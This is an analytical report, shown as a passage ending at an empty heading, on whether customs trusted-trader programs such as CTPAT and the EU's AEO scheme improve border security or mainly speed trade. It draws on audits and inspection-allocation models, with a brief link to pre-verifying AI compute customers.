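# Do trusted-trader programs improve security or mainly speed trade? The evidence, and what it means for pre-verified compute customers

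## How trusted-trader programs work and what a security gain would be

A trusted-trader program is a voluntary customs scheme that gives lighter or faster treatment to firms that meet set security or compliance criteria. The United States started its program, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), in November 2001, amid fears that terrorists might put a weapon of mass destruction in a shipping container. In June 2005 the World Customs Organization (WCO) adopted a set of international standards called the SAFE Framework. The European Union based its own program on these standards and has run it since 2008. Firms with the European status are called Authorised Economic Operators (AEOs).

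Governments give trusted-trader programs two aims. *The Authorised Economic Operators* (European Commission, 2023) says the EU's program exists "to strengthen the security of supply chains and to facilitate legitimate global trade". A program can achieve either aim without the other, and faster trade is much easier to observe than better security. This difference also matters for compute pre-verification, which would similarly vet a customer once, in advance, so that its later purchases of AI chips or cloud computing face fewer checks.

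### From application to lighter inspection

A furniture importer that wants to join CTPAT applies to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the program, and signs an agreement that lets CBP check its security. It then documents how it meets the program's minimum security criteria. *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, lists twelve groups of these criteria. The importer must have written procedures for controlling the high-security seals on its containers, put barriers around its cargo storage areas, screen the people it hires, and check its business partners for signs of money laundering or terrorist funding. A reviewer can confirm remotely that a written procedure exists, but someone has to visit the warehouse to check whether staff follow it.

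CTPAT has three tiers. At Tier 1 ("certified"), CBP has reviewed the firm's documents and investigated its background. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, this should take no more than 90 days where practicable. Tier 2 ("validated") requires a validation, in which a CBP specialist visits the firm to check that it has the security practices it claims. The law also requires on-site assessments at appropriate foreign locations in the firm's supply chain, if practicable within a year of certification. CBP must repeat the validation at least every four years. Tier 3 ("exceeding") is for firms whose practices go beyond the minimum.

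The main reward for membership is that it can lower a shipment's risk score. CBP's Automated Targeting System calculates this score by applying a set of rules to each arriving shipment, and officers use it to help decide what to inspect. A higher tier can lower the score further. For Tier 1, the U.S. Code caps the reduction at 20 percent of the threshold above which CBP treats a shipment as high-risk; it sets no such cap for the higher tiers. If the threshold were 100 points, for example, a Tier 1 importer could get at most 20 points off. With the full reduction, a shipment scoring 110 would drop to 90 and leave the high-risk group, while one scoring 130 would drop to 110 and stay in it. A reduction of this size therefore changes the classification only of cargo fairly near the threshold. Officers may still examine any shipment for any reason they think necessary.

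Members also get dedicated highway lanes at the Canadian and Mexican borders, priority when ports reopen after a disruption, and a named CBP specialist to call with questions, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017), an earlier audit of the same program. When CBP selects a member's shipment for examination, it moves it ahead of non-members' cargo where it can.

CBP may also withdraw some or all benefits from a member whose practices fall short, and it must suspend or expel a member that knowingly gives false information during validation. The firm can appeal in both cases.

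### The European version, and the size of both programs

The EU offers two trusted-trader statuses, and a firm can hold either or both. According to the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme*, both require a clean record on customs and tax rules, good record-keeping and financial solvency. The status for customs simplification (AEOC) also requires professional competence. The status for security and safety (AEOS) instead adds appropriate security measures, and only AEOS can be recognised in partner countries outside the EU. Both statuses bring fewer physical and documentary controls, so a firm can get lighter treatment without meeting the security criterion. The UK has the same two statuses, and HMRC's *Promotional material* (2025) lists a lower risk score among the possible benefits of the security status.

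CTPAT had almost 11,000 participants in August 2025, slightly fewer than the 11,490 it had in September 2016. Participants accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal 2023. The program employed 157 people in July 2025 and has a budget of $40.5 million a year, or roughly $3,700 per participant.

The EU program has more members. The European Court of Auditors' *Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti* (2023), the Croatian edition of its special report on AEOs, reports 18,210 authorizations in 2022, up from 512 in 2008. The 2022 total includes firms with only the simplification status. In 2020 AEOs took part in 74 percent of the EU's imports and 83 percent of its exports, but a firm can hold the status as a manufacturer, carrier, forwarder, warehouse keeper or customs agent, so vetted firms did not necessarily handle those goods from end to end. Figures like these measure how far a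 program reaches and don't show whether it has stopped any smuggling.

The EU is adding a "Trust and Check" status above AEO through a customs reform that received the European Parliament's final approval on 16 September 2026. Firms that apply undergo an audit and open their electronic systems to customs, which then checks their consignments less often (Eunews, 2026). According to Mondaq's *EU Co-Legislators Agree On UCC Proposal*, these traders are expected to be able to release goods into free circulation without active customs intervention. AEO status remains so that smaller firms can still hold a trusted status. Standing access to a firm's systems gives customs far more information than a visit every few years, although the records contain only what the firm has entered.

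### Four routes to a security gain

A security gain means that fewer violations get across the border, so there is less contraband and a smaller chance that it includes a weapon. A trade gain means that legitimate goods move with less delay or at lower cost. Some CTPAT benefits are only trade gains. Moving a member to the front of the line, for example, shortens the wait for an examination but doesn't change the examination. Examining members less often also saves them time and money, but by itself it gives officers fewer chances to find violations. A program that offers this benefit has to make up for the lost security elsewhere, and it might do so in four ways.

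**Members tighten their practices.** Our furniture importer had never tracked its container seals, but starts to because CTPAT requires it. A smuggler who used to slip packages into its containers on the way to the port loses that opportunity. This route improves security only if members change what they do. An importer that already tracked its seals, and now files paperwork to prove it, gets the trade gain but adds no security. The same measure can also bring both kinds of gain. The European Commission lists reduced theft and losses among the indirect benefits of AEO status, and a fence that keeps out thieves may also keep out smugglers.

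**The agency learns whom to trust.** Even if no member changes anything, CBP can learn things about a firm from a background investigation and a site visit that it can't learn from a cargo manifest. The European Court of Auditors explains the EU program on similar grounds. Customs can regard firms that meet the criteria as more reliable, more solvent and safer than ordinary traders, and so as a much smaller risk to the EU's financial interests. But the risk of lost revenue is different from the risk of a bomb in a container, and a firm with excellent accounts may have poor physical security. The security gain is that the agency can sort cargo by risk more accurately, provided it can distinguish good firms from bad ones when it reviews them. If nearly every applicant passes, the agency has learned little, though members' goods still move faster.

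**Inspectors move to riskier cargo.** Sorting shippers by risk improves security only if officers act on it. According to GAO, CTPAT allows CBP to concentrate its targeting and examinations on companies and imports with a higher or unknown risk. Suppose lighter treatment of members frees 1,000 hours of inspection a year. If officers spend those hours on shippers they know nothing about, they may well catch more. If the agency instead cuts the posts, it saves money, and if it uses the time to clear everyone's goods sooner, it speeds trade. Examinations of members' cargo fall by the same amount in each case, so evaluators have to look at what officers did with everybody else's cargo.

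**Smugglers are deterred.** Deterrence means that would-be violators never make an attempt because they expect to fail or be punished. The WCO intended the SAFE Framework to deter international terrorism, and membership might help if traffickers avoid firms that screen their staff and control their seals. But members benefit from having their cargo opened less often, which also makes it a good place to hide things. Traffickers who do avoid members may just use a non-member. This is called displacement, where violations move to another route, firm or method instead of being prevented.

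### The terms of measurement

The European Court of Auditors concluded that the AEO program serves both trade and security, but found that it lacked an adequate framework for measuring performance. Much of the available data on such programs comes from the agencies' own inspections and is easy to misread.

In 2017, GAO defined an examination as either an X-ray or gamma-ray scan of a container or a physical inspection. The examination rate is the share of shipments that officials examine, and the hit rate is the share of examined shipments in which they find a violation. A random baseline sample is a set of shipments chosen by chance for examination, which officials can use to estimate the violation rate in all shipments, including those they don't examine. The following invented figures show how these measures can conflict.

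| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments in a year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Targeted examinations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Examination rate | 1% | 5% |
| Shipments found in violation | 20 | 250 |
| Hit rate | 2% | 5% |
| Violation rate in a random baseline sample | 1% | 2% |
| Same rate in the year before the members joined | 1.2% | 2% |

Officers made 250 seizures from non-members' cargo and 20 from members', a ratio of more than twelve to one. Part of that gap arises because they examined non-members' cargo five times as often. The hit rate, or seizures per examination, corrects for this and is two and a half times as high for non-members. But officers chose these shipments because they seemed risky, and may have chosen differently in the two groups, so the hit rate is a poor guide to the cargo that nobody opened. In the random baseline sample, violations were twice as common in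 non-members' cargo. Based on that sample, targeted examinations caught 20 of an estimated 1,000 or so violations in members' cargo and 250 of about 2,000 in non-members' cargo.

Members in this example are half as likely to carry a violation, but this does not show that membership is the cause. Some of the gap may be a selection effect, meaning a difference that existed before the members joined, since careful firms may well be the ones that apply. A treatment effect is a change in a firm's security that membership itself causes. The last row of the table separates the two effects. Before joining, the future members had a violation rate of 1.2 percent, compared with 2 percent for everyone else, so selection accounts for 0.8 points of the present one-point gap. The remaining 0.2 points are treatment, provided that nothing else changed for those firms in the meantime.

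An effect that small is hard to establish even with random samples. If officers opened 10,000 of these firms' shipments at random in each of the two years, they would expect to find about 120 violations before joining and 100 after. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

A selection effect can still be useful. If an agency can identify firms that were already careful, it can send its inspectors elsewhere, which may make the border safer even if the program has no treatment effect. In that case, though, the agency cannot claim that the program made its members more secure.

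Displacement causes a different kind of error. Suppose that after the members joined, smugglers moved 200 violations from members' cargo to non-members'. The members' rate would fall from 1.2 to 1 percent, as in the table, and the non-members' rate would rise from 2 to 2.2 percent. The gap between the groups would widen, but the total would remain 3,200 violations.

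## Three views of what the programs achieve

Figures like those in the example would settle much of the argument about trusted-trader programs, but real evaluators have had far less evidence. As late as January 2026, GAO found that CBP had no current plan with outcome-based goals for CTPAT. People therefore judge the programs largely by their design and by how they benefit members, and they reach different conclusions. Customs authorities argue that the programs make borders safer. Many trade officials and businesses value them mainly for moving goods faster. GAO has warned since 2005 that the programs can make a border less safe if they reduce inspections of firms whose security nobody has properly checked.

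### The case that they improve security

A container of furniture may pass through a foreign factory, a trucking company, a warehouse and a port terminal before any American officer can look at it. Someone could slip a package inside at any of those points, and CBP has little power over what happens there. According to GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005), CBP said the US government would find it very difficult to regulate supply chain security abroad.

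CBP works through companies because, by its own account, it can provide the highest level of cargo security "only through close cooperation" with importers, carriers, brokers and manufacturers. The World BASC Organization, an international business alliance, reproduces that account on its page *CTPAT*.

Importers can pressure foreign suppliers in a way CBP can't, because they can take their business elsewhere. A Mexican trucking company may have no legal duty to CBP to fence its yard, but it will probably do so if its largest customer insists. CBP officials told GAO that members were requiring their suppliers to join CTPAT, and that they expected this to keep the program growing. Membership had already risen from about 1,700 companies in January 2003 to 7,312 in November 2004.

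Requiring suppliers to meet CTPAT's criteria may improve an importer's security. GAO cites research for the US Department of Transportation which found that importers who owned and operated their whole supply chain suffered fewer security breaches than others, because they had more control over it. Few importers own their whole supply chain, but supplier requirements may give the rest some of the same control. If an importer relies on a supplier's proof of membership, though, the assurance it gets is only as good as CBP's checks.

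CBP also argued that CTPAT makes better use of inspectors' time. When GAO wrote, almost 7 million containers a year were arriving at US seaports, and CBP said it could not physically inspect them all without disrupting commerce. Officers therefore have to choose which containers to inspect, with or without a trusted-trader program. According to CBP, CTPAT helps them choose well because it identifies companies that take security seriously and frees officers to inspect other companies' high-risk cargo.

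CBP also stressed that members' cargo still faces advance reporting requirements, scanning and random inspections. Similarly, the European Commission told the EU's auditors in its reply that the law in some cases denies AEO benefits to goods that customs has identified as a risk. On this view, officers trust a member's shipment by default but can stop trusting it if they learn something worrying about it.

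According to the European Commission, the World Customs Organization intended its SAFE Framework to secure customs revenue and promote trade as well as to deter terrorism. Supporters see no conflict among these goals, since the promise of faster trade persuades companies to accept the security requirements.

Independent support comes from the European Court of Auditors (2023), which concluded overall that the AEO program helps legitimate trade, strengthens supply chain security and protects the EU's financial interests, but that its rules, management and implementation need to improve. According to the report's French edition, *Opérateurs économiques agréés* (2023), the auditors examined the European Commission's rules and monitoring. They visited customs authorities in Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and the Netherlands, where they followed individual authorizations through the system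 and inspected a sample of AEOs' import declarations. They also sent a survey to every AEO registered in the EU.

This kind of audit can show that a program has sensible rules and that officials mostly follow them, but it is much less suited to detecting a fall in smuggling. The auditors say that AEOs commit markedly fewer infringements than other traders, but they give no figure there, and they take this to mean a lower risk of lost customs revenue. They also found that some member states use unreliable performance indicators. Their conclusion on security is best read as an informed judgment about a well-designed system, which supports the program but is much weaker evidence than a measured drop in violations.

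### The case that they mainly speed trade

People who treat these programs as trade measures rarely deny their security purpose. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses worldwide, is typical. It described AEO programs as a potentially powerful tool for both supply chain security and trade, provided governments implement them well enough for everyone to benefit (ICC, 2024). Its concern is who benefits. *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programmes*, a joint report by the ICC, the WCO and the World Trade Organization (WTO), found that the programs can make cross-border trade easier for smaller firms but that few of them take part.

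International trade law treats the programs similarly. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement covers authorised operators in Article 7.7, among its measures for making trade easier. Security and trade facilitation can be hard to separate in practice. In July 2023 the WCO spent five days in Manila training Philippine customs officials to validate companies' security practices. The training was part of a program called Accelerate Trade Facilitation, and WCO (2023) cites both the SAFE Framework and Article 7.7 as the standards for those validations.

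Some governments give economic reasons for having a program. Nigeria launched one in February 2025. According to WCO News, its importers, exporters and carriers were then struggling with high costs, partly because of burdensome customs and port controls. The Hong Kong Audit Commission examined Hong Kong's program as part of a review of how customs facilitates trade and promotes economic development. In the *World Customs Journal*, Schramm writes that the benefits of AEO status in Austria are mostly easier customs treatment, but also include lower costs for the company.

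These classifications are weak evidence because they depend heavily on who makes them. *The Post-9/11 Global Framework for Cargo Security* (Peterson and Treat, 2008), for example, places CTPAT among the new protocols for tracking and screening cargo, although it appeared in a journal of the US International Trade Commission. CBP's choice of what to record is more informative.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Accountability and transparency features in the United States’ Customs Trade Partnership* (2024) lists three performance measures that CTPAT must report every quarter. One is members' compliance with the security criteria, which stood at 98 percent. Another is the money importers in the program saved because CBP examined less of their cargo, which was $46 million in fiscal 2023. The third is the share of US imports, by value, that participants in CBP's partnership programs bring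 in. Only the savings figure is a direct estimate of a benefit, and the benefit is to trade. The compliance rate shows that CBP thinks members have the required practices, but not whether less contraband gets through.

If CBP's estimate is right, importers saved more in that year than the $40.5 million the government spends on the program. CTPAT might then be worth having as a trade measure even if it did nothing for security, although taxpayers pay for it and importers get the savings.

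A 2020 survey of 3,279 members also supports this view. The University of Houston conducted it, and the consultancy CT Strategies oversaw the project. According to CT Strategies' *CTPAT Insights* (2025), members ranked fewer examinations as the program's top benefit, and 56 percent believed they would lose business if they weren't members. CT Strategies sells help with CTPAT, so it has an interest in emphasizing commercial benefits. The results of a 2010 University of Virginia survey were more mixed, with the most important benefits including better workforce security as well as faster release and shorter waits.

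A program can still improve security when companies join to speed up their trade. Our furniture importer may care only about delays at the port, but to avoid them it has to control its container seals. The argument that the programs mainly speed trade is strongest where a firm can get lighter treatment without having to improve its security at all, as with the EU's status for customs simplification.

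### The case that they can weaken security

GAO's 2005 report on CTPAT is titled *Partnership Program Grants Importers Reduced Scrutiny with Limited Assurance of Improved Security*. Members' precautions are supposed to make up for the lighter inspection of their cargo. If nobody has confirmed that those precautions exist, the government has given up a safeguard in exchange for measures that members have only promised to take.

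CBP was relying heavily on companies' promises at the time. In the program's first years, it granted benefits as soon as a company applied. From February 2004, it reviewed a company's paperwork and, for importers, their compliance history before granting benefits, but by that November it had validated only about a tenth of its certified members.

GAO also warned that poor validation of CTPAT members could defeat the purposes of CBP's other layers of defense, including computerized targeting and checks at foreign ports. CBP uses several layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses, but they aren't independent. CTPAT membership can lower the risk score the targeting system produces, so misplaced trust in a company also makes the targeting worse.

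CBP agreed with most of GAO's recommendations but called the report's title misleading. It said GAO had put too much weight on validation and too little on the earlier reviews, and had left out the inspections that members' cargo still faces. GAO changed the title to make clear that the report covered only CTPAT, but kept its main criticism.

CBP was partly right about the earlier reviews, because a company's customs record and any intelligence about it are informative. But neither shows whether the company locks its warehouse. The remaining inspections limit the damage from misplaced trust without showing that the trust was deserved.

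The two agencies also disagreed about what kind of program CTPAT is. CBP described it as a voluntary partnership and discouraged its specialists from taking a set checklist on validation visits, because it didn't want to appear to be auditing companies. GAO accepted that companies join voluntarily, but argued that CBP must make sure they deserve lighter inspection because it affects the security of containers arriving in the United States. GAO's argument is stronger, because CBP is deciding which containers to leave unopened. A government can run a partnership on trust if it offers only advice or training.

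The 2005 report found limited assurance that the program improved security, but it did not show that the program made security worse, despite what its title might suggest. GAO studied CBP's procedures and a small number of company files, many of them incomplete. It did not set out to measure whether more contraband was arriving in members' cargo.

Five members of Congress had requested the report, including Senators Norm Coleman and Carl Levin, who led the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In 2006 Congress wrote CTPAT into law, keeping the lighter treatment for members but requiring more checking, with deadlines for validating them. In 2008 GAO reported that CBP had improved the program but still had difficulty verifying members' security practices.

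The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Pilot Program Act of 2023 required GAO to assess CTPAT's effectiveness. In the resulting audit, GAO suggested that if CBP had proper performance measures, it might find no improvement in members' involvement in security incidents, in which case it should not be lowering their risk scores. This goes further than the 2005 criticism because it questions whether members should get the program's main benefit at all.

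European institutions have raised some of the same concerns. In its proposed text for the EU's customs reform, reproduced in a European Parliament document, the European Commission describes AEOs as trustworthy but acknowledges that national practices diverge and that monitoring AEOs' compliance is a challenge. Earlier audits by the European Court of Auditors identified risks that AEOs were undervaluing goods and abusing the duty relief on low-value consignments.

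### Where the views are compatible

Suppose ten importers join a program. Seven already had good security, two improve theirs to qualify, and one claims to have locks and staff checks that don't exist. All ten get their goods faster. Two become more secure, as CBP would hope, and one gets lighter inspection it hasn't earned, as GAO feared. Each view is right about part of this program. Whether the border is safer overall depends on how much harm could come through the dishonest importer and on what inspectors do with the time they save.

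GAO and CBP also agree on more than their exchange over the title suggests. GAO called CTPAT promising and said members' efforts to tighten their security were valuable. It wanted CBP to verify those efforts, but it never recommended closing the program.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from considering different harms. Lost revenue and counterfeit goods matter in total, so a program does well against them if its members behave better on average. GAO's 2005 report was about terrorist weapons. It noted that experts considered a terrorist attack by container unlikely, but that one could cause widespread death and damage. The harm from a single bad member could then outweigh the good behavior of thousands of others. Someone could therefore believe, without contradiction, that AEO status reduces customs fraud and that CTPAT offers poor protection against a smuggled bomb.

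### The questions in dispute

What is left is mostly disagreement about facts, and it comes down to five questions.

1. Do members commit fewer violations than non-members? CBP officials told GAO that they don't expect members to be involved in security incidents, and gave this as part of the reason why CBP had not projected the work of responding to them. That is an assumption, and it needs testing. If members' cargo turned out to carry contraband as often as anyone else's, CBP would have no security reason to inspect it less.

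2. Is membership the cause? The claim that programs spread good practices to foreign factories and carriers requires that companies change what they do. The claim about inspectors' time does not, since a selection effect would be enough to support it.

3. Does the agency check members, and does it withdraw trust when they fail? CBP and GAO have disagreed most directly about this. Stricter checks give more assurance, but they also cost members more and feel less like a partnership, so they may put some companies off. A program that rarely expels anyone might have excellent members, or it might not be looking very hard.

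4. Where do the spared inspections go? CBP says that they go to other companies' high-risk cargo. The European Court of Auditors is more careful, and says only that a properly implemented program allows customs to concentrate on areas of higher risk. Only records of how officers treated non-members' cargo could show whether an agency has actually done so.

5. Do attackers adapt? There is reason to think that people who break customs rules look for weak points. A customs reform document on the website of the Council of the European Union cites the European Court of Auditors' view that uneven application of the rules lets non-compliant operators target EU entry points with lower levels of control. In 2017 the European Court of Auditors also noted that ports with fewer customs controls may attract more traffic. Smugglers who choose among ports in this way could choose among shippers too. They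 might bribe a member's driver, or set up a company with a spotless record and apply to join. A company's record from before it received lighter inspection would then be a poor guide to what its containers carry afterwards.

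## When lighter inspection of trusted firms makes a border safer

Moving inspections from trusted firms to others makes a border safer if the trusted firms' shipments are less likely to contain violations. This follows from arithmetic, at least while smugglers don't change routes in response. Models of attackers who look for the lightly inspected route, mostly at airports, show how quickly the benefit can shrink.

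### The break-even point

Let *s* be the trusted share of all cargo and *x* the trusted share of violating shipments. Officers inspect a fraction *t* of trusted cargo and a larger fraction *u* of all other cargo. Assume for now that inspections catch every violation in the cargo they cover, and that smugglers don't switch between the two groups.

The inspection rate across all cargo is *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *u*. If officers spread the same number of inspections evenly, they would catch that share of violations. With two rates, they catch *x* × *t* + (1 − *x*) × *u*. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from having a program:

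gain = (*s* − *x*) × (*u* − *t*)

Since *u* is larger than *t*, the gain is positive only if *x* is smaller than *s*, which means violations have to be rarer in trusted cargo than in the rest.

Suppose trusted firms ship half of all cargo, and officers replace a uniform inspection rate of 10 percent with 2 percent for trusted cargo and 18 percent for other cargo. The total number of inspections stays the same. If *x* is 20 percent, 200 of every 1,000 violating shipments travel in trusted cargo, and officers catch 4 of them. They catch 144 of the other 800. The total is 148, or 14.8 percent, compared with 10 percent under uniform inspection.

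| Share of violations in trusted cargo (*x*) | Caught at a uniform 10% | Caught at 2% and 18% | Caught at 2% and 10% (spared inspections not reused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 10% | 8.4% | 5.2% |

An agency could easily miss the bad case in the bottom row. If *x* is 60 percent and the agency reuses all the inspections it saves, officers would catch 12 violations in trusted cargo and 72 elsewhere. Members would account for only 14 percent of seizures, which would look like a good record even though they carried most of the contraband and the program had made the border less safe.

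The gain also depends on the size of the program. Members in the 20 percent row violate a quarter as often as other firms. If equally good firms shipped only a tenth of the cargo, cutting their inspection rate to 2 percent would raise the rate for everyone else from 10 to just under 11 percent, and the share of violations caught would rise only to about 10.6 percent.

### What happens if the agency keeps the savings

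If officers inspect trusted cargo less and do nothing extra with the time they save, the catch falls whatever the value of *x* (last column of the table). When *x* is 20 percent, it drops from 10 to 8.4 percent.

To avoid this loss, the agency must reuse a fraction of the spared inspections equal to members' violation rate divided by non-members' rate. If members violate a quarter as often, reusing a quarter of the spared inspections on non-members keeps the catch at 10 percent, and reusing more raises it. If members violate as often as non-members, the agency must reuse every spared inspection to break even.

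A treatment effect can also make up the loss. Under uniform inspection, 900 of the 1,000 violating shipments get through. With no redeployment, 196 of the members' 200 would get through, along with 720 of the other 800, for a total of 916. To bring the total back to 900, members would have to cut their violations by about 8 percent, from 200 to about 184. That percentage doesn't depend on *x*, because members only have to offset the inspections they no longer face.

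Eight percent is a low bar because uniform inspection was catching only a tenth of violations. When officers open few containers, preventing a small share of violations makes up for a large cut in inspections. If inspectors found only half of the contraband in the containers they opened, the bar would be about 4 percent.

Lighter inspection could also tempt smugglers to send more shipments through members' cargo. In the favorable case, where *x* is 20 percent and officers reuse all the spared inspections, 852 violating shipments get through instead of 900. If smugglers sent 49 more shipments through members' cargo, raising total violations by about 5 percent, that gain would disappear.

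### How light should the lighter inspection be?

In the arithmetic so far, whenever *x* is below *s*, officers catch the most by never inspecting trusted cargo. One reason to still inspect some of it is that some smugglers use the same route repeatedly, and a smuggler whom officers almost never inspect can continue for a very long time.

Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, worked out how to divide inspections in that situation. He was writing about profiling by ethnicity or nationality, and he assumed that officials know exactly how risky each person is. In his model, officials randomly pick people for a thorough search, with riskier people more likely to be picked, and may pick the same innocent person many times. The goal is to find the guilty person in as few searches as possible.

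Press's result is easiest to see with the inspection rates used above. Suppose 100 smugglers, 10 of them members and 90 non-members, hide contraband in every shipment they send. Members again ship half of all cargo, so a non-member's shipment is nine times as likely as a member's to contain contraband.

| Inspection rates (members / others) | Average shipments until officers inspect a member smuggler | Same for a non-member | Average over all 100 |
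|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% / 18% | 50 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 5% / 15% | 20 | 6.7 | 8 |

Inspecting in proportion to risk, at 2 percent for program members and 18 percent for everyone else, takes as long on average to find a smuggler as ignoring risk. Officers find most smugglers sooner, but the few inside the program go undetected for so long that the average doesn't improve. Press shows that the best rule is to inspect in proportion to the square root of risk. Cargo that is nine times as risky should then get three times the inspections, which here means 5 percent for members and 15 percent for everyone else.

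In this example, the square-root rule catches 14 percent of violating shipments, while inspection rates of 2 and 18 percent catch 16.4 percent. An agency that wants to stop as many violating shipments as possible should therefore favor a bigger gap between the rates than one that wants to uncover every smuggling operation quickly.

The rule also fits companies better than containers. Press assumed that one search settles whether a person is guilty, but finding one container clean is little evidence about the importer's next one. Customs agencies also keep records of past inspections, so they don't have to draw at random as if they had none. Press's result is a reason to keep inspecting trusted firms at a meaningful rate, but it doesn't establish what that rate should be.

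### Attackers who look for the trusted route

Smugglers who learn that trusted cargo is inspected 2 percent of the time, and other cargo 18 percent, have a reason to switch. If *x* starts at 20 percent, the program stops helping once 300 of the 800 violating shipments outside it have moved into it. If all 800 moved, officers would catch 2 percent of violations, a fifth of what they would catch with uniform inspection.

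The same condition applies to a single attacker, with *x* as the probability that the attacker can get a shipment into trusted cargo.

In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that attackers could make that probability very high. They studied a US system that used secret profiles to select airline passengers for extra screening, and claimed it was less secure than random selection. Passengers can tell when they get extra screening, so a group can learn over time which of its members the system rates as low-risk.

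In their example, an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an attacker 75 percent of the time, and basic screening does so 25 percent of the time. If the airport picks all 8 percent at random, it catches 29 percent of attackers. If it picks 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, it catches 26 percent of the attackers who are certain to avoid the profile, because they can be picked for a thorough search only at random.

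The profile flags 6 percent of passengers and treats the rest as low-risk, so by the break-even condition it beats random selection only if it flags more than 6 percent of attackers. A profile even slightly better than chance meets that condition, so the argument depends on attackers learning how the system rates them.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that an attacker may be discouraged by learning his rating. They imagined a lone attacker who will go ahead only if his chance of success is at least 25 percent. The system has a 60 percent chance of selecting him for thorough screening. Thorough screening would stop him 85 percent of the time, and basic screening 20 percent.

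If an attacker doesn't know his rating, his chance of success is 41 percent, so he attacks. If he learns it first, there is a 60 percent chance that he would face thorough screening, in which case he gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80 percent chance of success, so his overall chance of success falls to 32 percent.

This reversal is fragile. If the group has two people and the system rates them independently, there is a 64 percent chance that it rates at least one of them low-risk. The group's chance of success is then 51 percent, higher than if it had never checked. Martonosi and Barnett object that independence is a strong assumption, since intelligence services may notice connections between members. They are right that deterrence can change the answer, but their example doesn't show that it usually does.

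Trusted-trader programs are more exposed to this problem in one respect, because the agency tells a firm its status rather than leaving the firm to work it out. But joining takes months and involves a background investigation, which makes it much harder than taking a flight.

Martonosi and Barnett also asked which part of a screening system is most worth improving. They guessed that basic screening stops 20 percent of attackers, thorough screening stops 50 percent, and the system picks out half of attackers for thorough screening. Under these guesses, the system stops 35 percent of attackers overall. To raise that to 40 percent, basic screening would have to improve by 5 points, provided that thorough screening, which includes the basic checks, improves by as much. To get the same result by identifying attackers better, the share picked out for thorough screening would have to rise by about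 17 points.

The paper stresses that nobody knows the true values and that some improvements cost more than others. But the same reasoning applies to ports. An attacker who gets into the trusted group still faces whatever checks apply to all cargo, so improving those checks helps even when the agency has trusted the wrong firm.

### A trusted program with attackers inside it

Vetting can keep *x* low even when attackers try to join. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) estimated how good the vetting has to be. Their paper, *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, was a working paper for RAND, a US research organization, and later appeared in the *Journal of Transportation Security*. It models an airport program in which travelers who pass a background check get less screening, and all the effort saved goes to screening everyone else.

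More screening finds more weapons, but with diminishing returns. In the main example, ordinary screening catches 80 of 100 attackers. The background check rejects 70 percent of attackers who apply and 20 percent of innocent applicants. Rejected attackers go back to the ordinary line. The paper then calculates which reduction in trusted travelers' screening, up to 75 percent, lets the fewest attackers through.

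The table below gives their results, with *s* and *x* calculated from the application and rejection rates. For instance, if half of travelers apply, 40 percent end up trusted. The last three columns show how many of the 100 attackers get through.

| Attackers who apply | *x* | 10% of travelers apply (*s* = 8%) | 25% apply (*s* = 20%) | 50% apply (*s* = 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.0 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
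| 5% | 1.5% | 18.7 | 15.6 | 9.8 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 20.0 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 15% | 20.0 | 19.8 | 16.7 |
| All | 30% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.6 |

Without a program, 20 attackers get through. If *x* is larger than *s*, the best policy is to give trusted travelers no reduction in inspection, so the number stays at 20. Some reduction helps when *x* is smaller than *s*, though sometimes by too little to show after rounding. A program can therefore improve security even with attackers in it, but a small program can do so only if there are few of them.

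The 19.6 in the bottom right cell assumes that the airport cuts trusted travelers' screening by the optimal amount, about 16 percent. By the paper's formula, the maximum cut of 75 percent would let about 26 attackers through, even though *x* is still below *s*. Ordinary screening is already good in this example, so extra effort there adds little, while a deep cut in the trusted line loses a lot. When returns diminish like this, the break-even condition guarantees a gain only from a small shift of effort.

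In practice, nobody could choose the right reduction in inspection, because nobody knows how many attackers have applied. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend designs that would improve security at any reduction being considered. A better background check widens the margin for improving security. If it rejects 90 percent of attackers, 13.3 get through when every attacker and half of travelers apply.

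Conditions are more favorable for trusted-trader programs in cargo than at this airport, because customs officers open only a small fraction of containers. They are far from the point where more inspections stop being useful, so the simple break-even condition should be more accurate for cargo than for the airport. Similarly, the paper finds that an airport program withstands infiltration better when ordinary screening is worse.

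The paper also considers two other ways that attackers might exploit the program. They could trick or force a genuine trusted traveler into carrying a weapon, or a member could turn to terrorism after passing the background check. Background checks don't help when a member is coerced, so the model keeps screening of trusted travelers to at least a quarter of the normal level, a floor the paper calls arbitrary but reasonable. To catch members who turn to terrorism later, the paper suggests one or two extra checks a year at unpredictable times, which could double or triple the cost per member. An honest importer whose driver takes a bribe poses much the same problem for customs as the tricked traveler.

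These are best-case estimates because, in the model, attackers keep coming to the checkpoint even when their chances there get worse, while some real attackers would probably choose another target or another way in. On the other hand, the model leaves out the chance that police arrest an attacker who applies, which could deter others.

RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) concludes that a trusted-traveler program can improve security even if some attackers compromise it, provided that the resources saved go to screening the remaining public and that many people take part. CTPAT is large enough to meet the second condition, since its members bring in about half of US imports by value.

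### Getting members to keep their promises

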